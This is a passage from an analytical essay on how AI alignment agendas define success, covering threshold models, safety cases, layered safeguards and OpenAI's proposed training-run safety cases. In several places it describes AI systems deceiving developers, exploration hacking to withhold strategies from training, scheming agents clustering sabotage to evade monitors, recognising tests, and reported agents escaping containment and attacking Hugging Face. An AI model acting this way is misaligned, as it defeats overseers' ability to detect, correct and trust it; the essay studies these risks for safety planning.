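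Newton also had no deadline, whereas MIRI wanted to resolve enough confusion before anyone built AI with general human-level abilities, and Soares called haste essential. A correct theory that arrives after that may be too late to help. The comparison with Newton is a good argument for letting some people work without a named application, but researchers pursuing an agenda with a deadline still need to show that they are on course.

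### MIRI's verdict on its own research

MIRI did try to forecast its progress. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) compares what MIRI's staff had expected from each research area with what happened. For 2016, they had predicted significant progress on teaching AI systems human values and on tolerance of errors, and little on how an agent can trust a more capable successor. The opposite happened. MIRI had since merged most of these areas into one category, so the errors partly cancelled out, and it warned readers that this made its forecasts look more accurate than they were. MIRI was unusually candid, but it had forecast only how much progress it would make by its own judgement, not whether the results would make AI safer.

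In the 2018 essay, Soares was optimistic about a newer programme that combined theory with software experiments. He wrote that nobody involved expected it to end soon, and that some hoped it might lead to ways of attacking all the basic alignment problems. In its December 2020 strategy update, MIRI reported that this work had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication first, since it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year to continue their work independently.

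MIRI was probably sincere when it called the newer programme a failure, since it had every incentive to claim success. But it had not published the programme's technical details or a standard for judging it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ideas were wrong or MIRI gave up too early.

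## Binary, graded and threshold definitions compared

One way to state the kind of standard that MIRI never published is to let x stand for the quality of an agenda's results, from 0 for no progress to 1 for everything the researchers set out to produce. A definition of success then gives each x a value, V(x):

- Binary: V(x) is 1 if x = 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Graded: V(x) rises steadily with x. The simplest case is V(x) = x.
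- Threshold: V(x) is 1 if x is at least T, and 0 otherwise, where T is a level that somebody fixes in advance.

A binary definition is therefore a threshold definition with T = 1.

### One agenda under each definition

Suppose an agenda aims to build a tool for auditing models, and everyone agrees on how good the tool is likely to be.

| Quality x | Chance | Binary | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 | Graded |
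|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | | 5% chance of success | 20% chance | 50% chance | Mean quality 0.45 |

People who agree about what the researchers will achieve can still give the agenda a 5%, 20% or 50% chance of success, depending on which definition they use. The 0.45 is an average, so reporting it as a 45% chance would be a mistake. It also doesn't show how widely the outcomes vary. An agenda certain to reach exactly 0.45 would have the same average but no chance of success under the other three definitions.

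The six earlier cases use all three forms, and several use more than one.

| Case | Form | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Binary | No plausible counterexample |
| Matching sampling principle | Threshold | Squared error no larger than sampling's for the same compute |
| Full reverse engineering | Binary goal, graded tests | "Full understanding", which nobody has defined |
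| Auditing | Threshold goal, graded tests | "Most" problems, without a number |
| Scalable oversight | Graded for PGR, threshold for sandwiching | None for PGR; expert performance for sandwiching |
| Agent foundations | Binary | A proof that the criterion or every desideratum holds |

ARC's principle has the most exact threshold, and sandwiching requires expert performance. But neither threshold comes from an estimate of how good a method must be to prevent a disaster, which is the threshold T that matters for sufficiency.

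### The first critical try

*AGI Ruin*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the best-known argument that the outcome is all or nothing. Engineers usually succeed by learning from earlier failures. Developers can notice and correct faults in an AI system that is too weak to do much damage. Yudkowsky argues that once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, an alignment failure does kill everyone, and nobody is left to learn from it. He calls the first time anyone runs such a system the "first critical try".

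He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. For comparison, he cites the sigmoid, a complicated function that most early neural networks used and that passes training signals badly through many layers. Researchers took decades to popularise the ReLU, a much simpler function that works better. The field could survive that delay because a poor choice of function only made networks worse.

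*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives an example from space flight, where engineers also get one attempt at a time. Engineers lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours into the feed lines during the long flight, and that the vapours exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could use that lesson on the next probe.

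Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". This threshold is well below x = 1, and it requires neither a proof of safety nor an AI with perfect human values. He also thinks that anyone who could get the risk below near-certain extinction could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort.

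In Yudkowsky's view, success also requires an AI that can safely carry out a task large enough to prevent a rival from building a dangerous AI. A sponge is perfectly safe, he points out, but building one would not stop a rival from doing so six months later.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failure, and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. Christiano thinks the greater difficulty is institutional. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it's too late.

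He also doubts that there are hard thresholds in what AI can do. He expects systems to gradually get better at improving themselves, and developers to keep training them as they improve, so no safety method has to keep working through one enormous leap in capability. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* answers that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between failures that people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer".

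Both points seem right. If progress is gradual, the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, so evidence from the safe system will be more useful. But no test on a system that couldn't seize power can fully show what a similar system would do once it could. The argument is a strong reason to think that nobody will be able to measure T directly beforehand, but it doesn't show that T is high.

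### When nobody knows the threshold

Suppose the world really is all or nothing, so that any x of at least T saves everyone and any lower x saves nobody. Suppose also that people know only that T lies between 0.5 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. The chance that research of quality x is good enough is then

P(T ≤ x) = 2x − 1, for x between 0.5 and 1

and zero for any x below 0.5. For the auditing agenda, quality 0.6 has a 20% chance of being enough, 0.8 has a 60% chance, and 1 is certain to be enough. The agenda's overall chance of success is

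(0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.15 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.20

This happens to match the 20% for a known threshold of 0.8, but nearly a third of it comes from the outcome at 0.6, which would be a failure under that threshold.

The expected value of research therefore rises gradually as quality increases beyond 0.5, even though no outcome is partly successful. Improving the tool from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 40 percentage points to the chance of survival, because there is a 40% chance that T lies between those levels, while improving it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds nothing. If T were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that x is enough would be x, and the agenda's chance of success would equal its mean quality, 45%. A graded definition would then give the right expected value for an all-or-nothing world.

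This shows that partial progress can have value even if humanity either survives or doesn't. People who accept this can still disagree about almost everything else, because the result depends on where they think T lies. If they put it between 0.9 and 1, a quality of 0.8 is worth nothing and the agenda's chance of success falls to 5%.

Nobody has good evidence about where T lies. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made their case for a general audience in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A Lawfare review lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions that the book leaves open and perhaps could not settle.

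Carlsmith builds the same uncertainty into his account of AI safety. His *problem profile* is the set of technical facts that people can't change, such as which kinds of training produce models that scheme against their developers. His *competence profile* is the range of problems that civilisation would manage to survive. To get the overall chance of avoiding failure, he multiplies the probability of each problem profile by the chance of surviving it, then adds up the results.

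For simplicity, he sometimes arranges the profiles on a single scale of hardness. At the harder end, problems such as deception and opaque reasoning occur in more systems and take more effort to fix. He acknowledges that this scale is incomplete, since heavy investment in interpretability might work well for one version of the problem and badly for another. Two problems that are equally hard overall can therefore have very different thresholds for a particular agenda.

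### Disagreement about the curve

Yudkowsky himself pictures success as a smooth curve. MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is about a company that wants to use drones to buy and sell goods, and whose boss isn't worried about security. An investor thinks raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. A security expert replies that hard work multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves them fivefold only brings them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success rounds to 0.0% in both cases.

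The expert is more hopeful about a project that starts with a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in odds would raise to about 47%. Plotting the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds gives a *logistic curve*, which is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. An unknown threshold produces a similar curve if T is most likely to be near the middle of its range and less likely towards the ends. So the logistic curve already allows for gradual gains. Yudkowsky claims that alignment research is far out on the flat lower end.

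Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disagrees about the location. In *Success without Dignity*, he argues that "every bit of improvement in the situation helps our odds". He imagines a future with "minimal dignity", in which the groups working on AI risk stay about the same size and make no very surprising discoveries. Even then, he gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. AI of roughly human ability might be easy to align, and the aligned systems could then outnumber the misaligned ones and help to contain them. None of the safeguards would be very reliable, but they may still be enough to prevent a takeover.

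Karnofsky expects the whole effort to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, as he thinks most successful ventures do, including the eradication of smallpox. This is a fair point about messy organisations, but a vaccination campaign that failed in one district could try again, and Yudkowsky says people won't be able to do that with AI alignment. Karnofsky's other example, the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945, is a closer match because some failures could have been irreversible. But it is only one case, and he doesn't claim to know the reasons for it.

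He also argues that an AI takeover is "a pretty specific event", so people should need strong reasons to think it certain. Yudkowsky and Soares treat survival as the specific event. They argue, as *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* summarises it, that AI could end up pursuing a huge number of ends, the vast majority of them incompatible with human survival. Whether takeover or survival looks like the specific event depends on how reliably training produces the goals that developers intend, so neither argument can replace evidence about training.

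Carlsmith also counts each reduction in risk. He wants people to improve civilisation's competence wherever a little more effort does the most good, and warns that insisting on provably safe systems could draw effort away from less rigorous methods that would help. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, however, argues that people probably survive anyway in worlds where they can see problems and fix them step by step, so safety research should concentrate on worlds where this process fails. In the example, that means ignoring gains above T. Carlsmith's approach is compatible with this focus, and he is disturbed by how many plans seem to amount to dying if the problem is hard.

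Christiano's research targets cases in which almost everything goes wrong, though he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier worlds. He advises people who think the situation looks doomed to maximise the log odds of success. A fivefold improvement in the odds then counts the same whether the chance of success starts at one in a million or at 15%. This helps researchers who don't know how likely success is, and it gives them no reason to pretend that the problem is easy. But log odds are a poor measure of how much safer the world has become, because the first improvement raises the chance of success by about four in a million and the second raises it by about 32 percentage points.

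### Thresholds that move

The required level also depends on which AI systems exist. Carlsmith describes each developer as having a *safety range*, which extends to the most powerful systems it can build and use safely, and a *capability frontier*, which is the most powerful system it has built so far. Safety research extends the range, but other work keeps advancing the frontier. If the quality of an auditing tool rises from 0.70 to 0.75 in a year while the required level rises from 0.65 to 0.80, the tool will no longer be good enough at the end of the year, even though it has improved.

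One reason is that existing methods get weaker as AI systems become more capable. Karnofsky expects debates between more capable systems to be harder for people to judge. Advanced models may also notice signs that they are being tested. If developers train a model on its internal states to discourage bad intentions, a more capable model is more likely to learn to manipulate those states.

New problems may also appear. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If such deception appears about as early as the typical alignment problem, about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after deception does. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that the later problems hardly matter unless researchers solve deception, because everyone dies otherwise, and that once they solve it they can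 go on to study the others. This is a good reply as long as researchers can tell whether they have solved deception, but a model that hides its aims well enough would look like a success.

An agenda might need to reach its threshold only once. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes one hopeful scenario in which people create a robustly aligned replacement for human researchers, which then solves the remaining alignment problems. Carlsmith counts on similar help when he leaves still more powerful systems for later. If a superintelligence trying its hardest couldn't work out how to go further safely, people wouldn't have managed it either. With such help, today's research would need to be good enough only for the first systems that can take over the work.

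Yudkowsky thinks there is no such easy intermediate step, because an AI weak enough to be safe by default would be too weak to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano doesn't think any single act has to prevent this. He thinks aligned systems could lower the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly and using up resources that a rogue AI would need.

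The speed of AI progress also matters when the threshold for success moves. Karnofsky thinks only months could separate AI of roughly human level from something far more capable. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research will mainly produce more copies of themselves or more capable successors. A million copies of a system that people know how to align would pose fewer new problems than one system far beyond human ability, and could do a great deal of safety research in the meantime. With a moving threshold, "good enough for any model released by the end of 2027" is a much weaker claim than "good enough".

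### More than one dimension

A single x also assumes that quality can go on one scale. Suppose researchers are comparing two auditing methods on safety, coverage and cost.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour it catches, where it works | 95% | 70% |
| Share of dangerous behaviour in systems it works on | 40% | 90% |
| Added cost of development | 10% | 100% |

Measurements alone can't determine whether method A or method B is better, because the ranking also depends on whether companies will use them and which systems could cause a catastrophe. If every company used both methods fully, A alone would catch 38% of all dangerous behaviour and B alone would catch 63%, so B would rank higher. If competition stops companies from accepting more than 50% in extra costs, none will use B, and A will rank higher. A also ranks higher if a catastrophe could come only from the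 kinds of system it covers.

A weighted average gives a single score, but it lets a strength in one area make up for a fatal weakness in another. If Yudkowsky's sponge gets 1 for safety, 1 for low cost and 0 for usefulness, it averages 0.67 despite being useless. Multiplying the scores gives it zero, and Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean for much the same reason. But under multiplication, doubling the coverage fully offsets halving the safety, which may be a terrible trade-off.

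Another approach is to set a minimum for each dimension and require a method to meet them all, as MIRI did with its desiderata for corrigibility. This makes it clear what counts as success if the requirements are precise. But it doesn't distinguish a method that narrowly misses one minimum from one that misses them all by a wide margin.

Carlsmith ranks outcomes but does not score them. Safety with Benefits, which he calls "victory", is the best, followed by costly non-failure (Safety without Benefits) and then loss of control. He leaves open how much risk to Safety the Benefits would justify, which anyone choosing between agendas needs to settle. Suppose one agenda offers an even chance of victory or loss of control, while another is certain to produce costly non-failure. If victory is worth 1 and loss of control 0, the first agenda has an expected value of 0.5. Someone who values costly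 non-failure at 0.9 should prefer the second agenda, and someone who values it at 0.3 should prefer the first, even if they agree on all the facts about the research.

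## Complete solution or one layer of a safety case

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard, so how good an agenda's result must be depends on what else protects people from the system. An auditing tool that misses a third of dangerous behaviour might be enough for a company that runs its model on an isolated computer, but useless to one that gives its model free use of the internet. Engineers in other industries set out such dependencies in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed using this method, already common in six British industries, for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe.

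### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a tree of claims. At the top is a claim such as that a system will not cause a catastrophe if a company uses it in a certain way. The developer breaks this into smaller claims until each one can rest directly on evidence, such as a test result or a proof. At each step, the developer must argue that the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. For example, a developer who divides "no catastrophe" into "the model will not leave its server" and "the model will not develop weapons of mass destruction" has to explain why there is no other route to a catastrophe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also lists *defeaters*, which are possible facts that would undermine a piece of evidence. The developer has to answer each of them.

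Clymer and colleagues group the arguments for safety into four types:

| Type | What the developer argues |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | The measures around the system stop it from causing one |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe |

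They expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful. They also rated 16 example arguments on how soon anyone could make each one, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

Alignment research mainly supplies evidence that a system is trustworthy, and an agenda that has to support only one claim in a safety case needs a much narrower success condition than a complete solution does. For example, one of Clymer and colleagues' templates uses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The developer argues that the system would know if its actions were harmful, and that it believes they are harmless. ELK research could establish what the system believes, but someone else would have to show that it knows enough about the consequences of its actions. ELK could therefore succeed completely and the safety case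 could still fail if the system mistakenly believed that a dangerous plan was safe.

Agent foundations might contribute definitions to a safety case instead of evidence. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that these routine steps raise hard scientific questions when the system is a highly capable AI, and that agent foundations researchers are already studying those questions. To state the top claim properly, a developer might need a theorem about where an agent ends and its environment begins, though the theorem wouldn't make any system safe.

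Dividing the work this way gives each agenda a smaller task but doesn't make the top claim more likely to be true, because every part has to hold, as with oversight in stages.

### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched the safety case a developer might make for a system trained by debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. The system is an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it and is slightly more capable than people. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The top claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes, and the sketch focuses on the risk that it sabotages research, for instance by faking data.

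Four claims support the top one:

| Claim | What debate research could supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible | A proof that such play needs only a realistic amount of computation | Evidence that the agent did not hold back good strategies during training |
| An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small share of cases | A proof that a short debate gives nearly the same verdict as an exhaustive one | Evidence that human judges make few systematic mistakes |
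| The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent | A way to score the agent's work as it goes along | Frequent retraining, correctly set up |
| Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome | Nothing directly | Analysis of possible attacks, and a secure datacentre |

Even the claim about training depends on work from other agendas. A model could engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training never rewards them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable way to rule this out a major gap. Their ideas for closing it include model organisms, interpretability and formal explanations of the kind ARC is looking for. ARC could therefore help debate succeed without completing its own plan.

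Debate research most directly addresses the claim about wrong answers, but nobody has the correct answers needed to check that claim directly. The developer instead compares debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated person judge each branch. This process would take far too long to run, but the developer hopes to prove that a single debate reaches nearly the same verdict.

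Such a proof would not show that the exhaustive process finds the truth. If people share a bias, the simulated judges will have it too, however many branches they consider. Developers could test human judges on mathematical questions with known answers, but the judges might do worse on questions that nobody can verify. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. They also give no evidence for stability, the claim that small errors in the inputs won't change the conclusion. A better debate protocol might make that claim unnecessary.

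The last claim turns the error rate into a risk of harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs at least ten bad ones to sabotage the research. If 0.1% of its actions are bad and they occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. If 1% are bad, the chance is more than half. But a scheming agent would concentrate its errors. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, and its average would still be 0.1%. The developer therefore has to show how errors can cluster as well as how often they occur.

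Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Their sketch also applies only where a few bad actions can do little damage. If one action could be disastrous, retraining the agent afterwards comes too late, and a low error rate is no longer enough.

The sketch nevertheless gives debate researchers a success condition they could meet. They would have to prove that, in a game realistic debaters can learn to play well, the best strategies almost always lead to the verdict that an exhaustive debate would reach. This is far more precise than asking whether debate "works". A sceptic could object that the sketch leaves the hard problems to other researchers, and the table does give that impression. But the sketch identifies those problems, which makes it clear that a proof about debate would not prove the agent safe.

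### The arithmetic of layers

All the claims in a branch of the tree usually have to be true, whereas safeguards can back each other up. A dangerous action gets through only if every safeguard misses it. Suppose a company has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same action is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

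Now suppose that a common cause defeats all three in 5% of cases, perhaps because the model has found a kind of attack that none of the designers thought of. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so in the remaining 95% of cases it must miss a share q such that

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

This makes q about 5.3%. The chance that all three miss is then

0.05 + 0.95q³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

The company is about 50 times worse off than it would be with independent safeguards, but testing any one safeguard would give the same 10% in both cases.

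Adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly helps. If a fourth safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions and shares the others' weakness, the share that all of them miss stays at 5.0%. A much cruder fourth safeguard that misses half of all dangerous actions, but independently of the others, cuts that share to 2.5%. The crude safeguard would look far worse on a benchmark of ordinary failures, so the team that built it might well conclude that it had failed, even though it adds more protection.

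A success condition for a layer must therefore mention the other layers. "Catches 90% of dangerous actions" is incomplete, and "catches at least half of the dangerous actions that the company's existing safeguards miss" is closer to what the company needs to know. The second condition is harder to test, because researchers have to find or build cases in which the existing safeguards fail. The result may also no longer hold once the company replaces one of those safeguards.

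One real incident gives some idea of how layers work in practice. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a mistake in the network's configuration and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring worked even though containment had failed, so the two layers had different weaknesses, at least in this case.

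OpenAI also replayed the records of an incident in July, when its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is weaker evidence because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after that incident. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the new monitors, whereas a live model might try to avoid them.

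### Which methods fail together

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask which alignment methods are likely to fail for the same reasons. They contrast the search for one extremely dependable method with *defence in depth*, which means layering several imperfect protections and is standard in fields such as nuclear power.

One paper compares seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, collusion between AI systems, or models that start deceiving their developers early in training. The three methods that fit most easily into present training practice are training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalization. These three share almost all their weaknesses. All of them assume, for example, that checking an answer is substantially easier than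 producing it. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than it would from three methods with different weaknesses.

Two of the methods avoid many of these weaknesses but would be expensive. One is Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own. The other is iterated amplification, which builds up a system's abilities from small tasks that a person has divided up and supervised. Dung and Mai doubt that companies would accept the cost while competing with one another.

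Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Early deception could defeat representation engineering, but a successful debate could expose the deception. Collusion between the debaters could defeat debate but wouldn't affect representation engineering. Both methods could still fail if a model learned to behave well in training and differently elsewhere. They think this problem, the most widespread one, could defeat six of the seven methods, including both in the most promising pair.

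Their analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory. It shows that certain methods could fail together but doesn't estimate how often they would. In the example of the three safeguards, a common cause of failure that occurred in 0.05% of cases instead of 5% would hardly matter. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, researchers would have to run several safeguards on the same model organisms and count the cases that they all miss.

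### Whether to demand a complete solution

That layers might fail from a common cause is also the best reason to want something more ambitious than another layer. In *returning to arc*, Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

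He expects the breakdown to affect many methods at once. Researchers are trying many ways to influence what models learn, but all of them fail if very capable models end up gaming their training however developers arrange it. Monitoring and control depend on people recognising malicious behaviour. Most of these methods may fail at the same time once people can't recognise such behaviour even when an AI adviser points it out, because they can't trust the adviser. Methods for detecting misalignment might still work, but developers would learn only that they have a problem.

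A commenter on Christiano's essay thinks something like this is already happening. As far as the commenter can tell, the recent security incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, even though the companies had invested very differently in alignment. This is only an impression, but it is what we would expect if the companies' methods shared a weakness.

Christiano thinks that if existing methods break down, their main value will have been to provide extra time, probably months or years rather than decades. Somebody would then need a different approach that was already well advanced. He presents ARC's work as the most promising "backup plan".

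Nobody, however, is offering a complete solution. ARC's plan is among the most ambitious, and Christiano gives it only about a 10% chance of achieving its main goals in time. He also thinks it makes sense for many people to work on existing methods. In his view, these could in principle be enough in 70–80% of cases, but AI might still take over because developers apply them badly. In those cases, better safety layers would help more than a new theory. Funders who insisted on complete solutions would have to reject nearly everything, including the work most likely to help in the scenario Christiano considers more probable.

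The time that partial safeguards buy can also be valuable if carefully restricted early AI systems can use it to do alignment research, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. Christiano agrees that buying time would help, but he expects those months to be chaotic. He thinks there will be too few people to deal with urgent threats, and that AI systems will produce conceptual research that looks good but isn't. If the aim is to buy time, a success condition should state how much time is needed and what work people will have ready to do with it.

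The arithmetic supports requiring only that at least one safeguard should keep working when the common cause of failure is present. That safeguard need not solve the whole problem or perform best on ordinary cases. ARC's approach is a reasonable candidate because mechanistic estimates don't depend on a person recognising bad behaviour. But ARC's plan still relies on a catastrophe detector that a deceptive system might fool.

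### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Developers mostly discussed safety cases as something to write before releasing a model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began to ask for similar evidence during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was waiting for more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions.

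On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour.

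The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of technical evidence:

- For alignment, developers should check their training data for tasks that reward cheating, and measure whether the model recognises that it is being tested. If it does so too often, the run should stop.
- For containment, they should have versions of the model itself attack the environment in which they are training it, and fix whatever weaknesses it finds.
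- For monitoring, they should show that their system catches a high share of misaligned actions and can pause the run before one does harm.

Some of this is ordinary security engineering, but the limit on test recognition needs alignment research. Developers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but a model may recognize a test and act on that without mentioning it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. A reliable measure of test recognition would be a useful result for interpretability, even if researchers understood nothing else about the model. Monitoring has the same difficulty as auditing, because nobody knows the total number of misaligned actions, so developers can't be sure what share they catch.

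The proposal also covers how people should judge the evidence. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member would write a dissent looking for flaws in the case, and the training team would have to respond. The senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run. If someone later found a flaw that might invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, OpenAI would be ready to pause every run that relied on the case. After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find its cause, for example by removing one part of the training to see whether the behaviour still appeared.

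These rules improve on most agendas by making success depend on a judgement by named people, but those people work for the company that wants to continue training. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the list good but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the decisions will rest on unprincipled judgements made under heavy commercial pressure. He would slow development directly and work on a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

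Westover is right that the science is immature, and Buhl and colleagues say much the same about their own sketch. That immaturity is a stronger objection to treating safety cases as permission to continue than to using them to plan research, because a case that clearly fails still shows which evidence is missing.

Another criticism, from safety engineering, is that work on AI safety cases tends to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas other industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI's proposal partly meets this objection because it applies before training continues, but it covers only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

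OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and was changing how much it relied on each layer as a model moved towards release. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access to the world, the company has to rely more on alignment. An alignment method could therefore be good enough for a model in a sealed datacentre but not for the same model on a customer's computer. Monitoring also requires an estimated 20% more computing power for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security.

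OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a defending model and the model it guards against were trained similarly, they may well share a flaw, and if they colluded, two layers would fail at once.

In the same month, OpenAI agreed to let outside groups examine part of its evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess over four months:

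1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, people would be able to detect it.

Some of these claims depend on others. If people couldn't detect a model's reasoning about subversion, months of apparent good behaviour inside the company would be much weaker evidence, because the model might have made attempts that nobody noticed. Research that makes such reasoning detectable would therefore strengthen the evidence for at least one other claim.

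## Negative results and side benefits as success

Some alignment research doesn't work, so it will never support a claim in a safety case. The researchers may still have learned something worth knowing, and people who run agendas sometimes count this as success. Whether they are right to do so depends on how much the failure reveals about the idea behind the work.

A counterexample can immediately show that an approach fails. ARC used counterexamples to reject the winning strategies in its ELK contest, and MIRI used them to show that utility indifference doesn't make an agent fully corrigible. Experiments are rarely as decisive, because a good idea can fail when researchers choose the wrong test or run it badly.

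### When a failure is informative

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 research ideas are sound. Researchers test all of them, and 90% of the sound ideas pass, but only 20% of the unsound ones do. Ten sound ideas and 720 unsound ones fail. Failing the test therefore lowers an idea's chance of being sound from 10% to about 1.4% (10 in 730).

If the test is so easy that 80% of unsound ideas pass too, then ten sound ideas and 180 unsound ones fail. Failure now lowers the chance only to 10 in 190, or about 5%. In general, if p is the chance that an idea is sound before the test, a is the share of sound ideas that pass and b is the share of unsound ideas that pass, then

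chance that a failed idea is sound = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

| Test | Sound ideas that pass | Unsound ideas that pass | Chance of being sound after failing | Chance of being sound after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 90% | 20% | 1.4% | 33% |
| Too easy | 90% | 80% | 5% | 11% |
| Badly run | 30% | 20% | 9% | 14% |

A failed test should count as a finding only if a sound idea would probably have passed. Sound ideas often fail the badly run test, and failing it barely lowers the chance that an idea is sound. The easy test meets the condition, but failing it is still fairly weak evidence against an idea because unsound ideas fail it only twice as often as sound ones.

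An informative failure is a success only for the project that produced it. If a good test shows that an agenda's central idea is wrong, the agenda has failed, even though the team that ran the test has done its job.

### Sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features. The team hoped these features would match the model's own concepts. At first it measured progress by reconstruction error, the part of the original activations that the features fail to reproduce.

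Google DeepMind's team found autoencoder designs with lower reconstruction error and showed that the method still worked on very large models. But the team now thinks it learned little from its first six months of this work about whether autoencoders could make models interpretable. Perfect reconstruction would have been impressive, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant, since useful and useless methods could both have achieved it.

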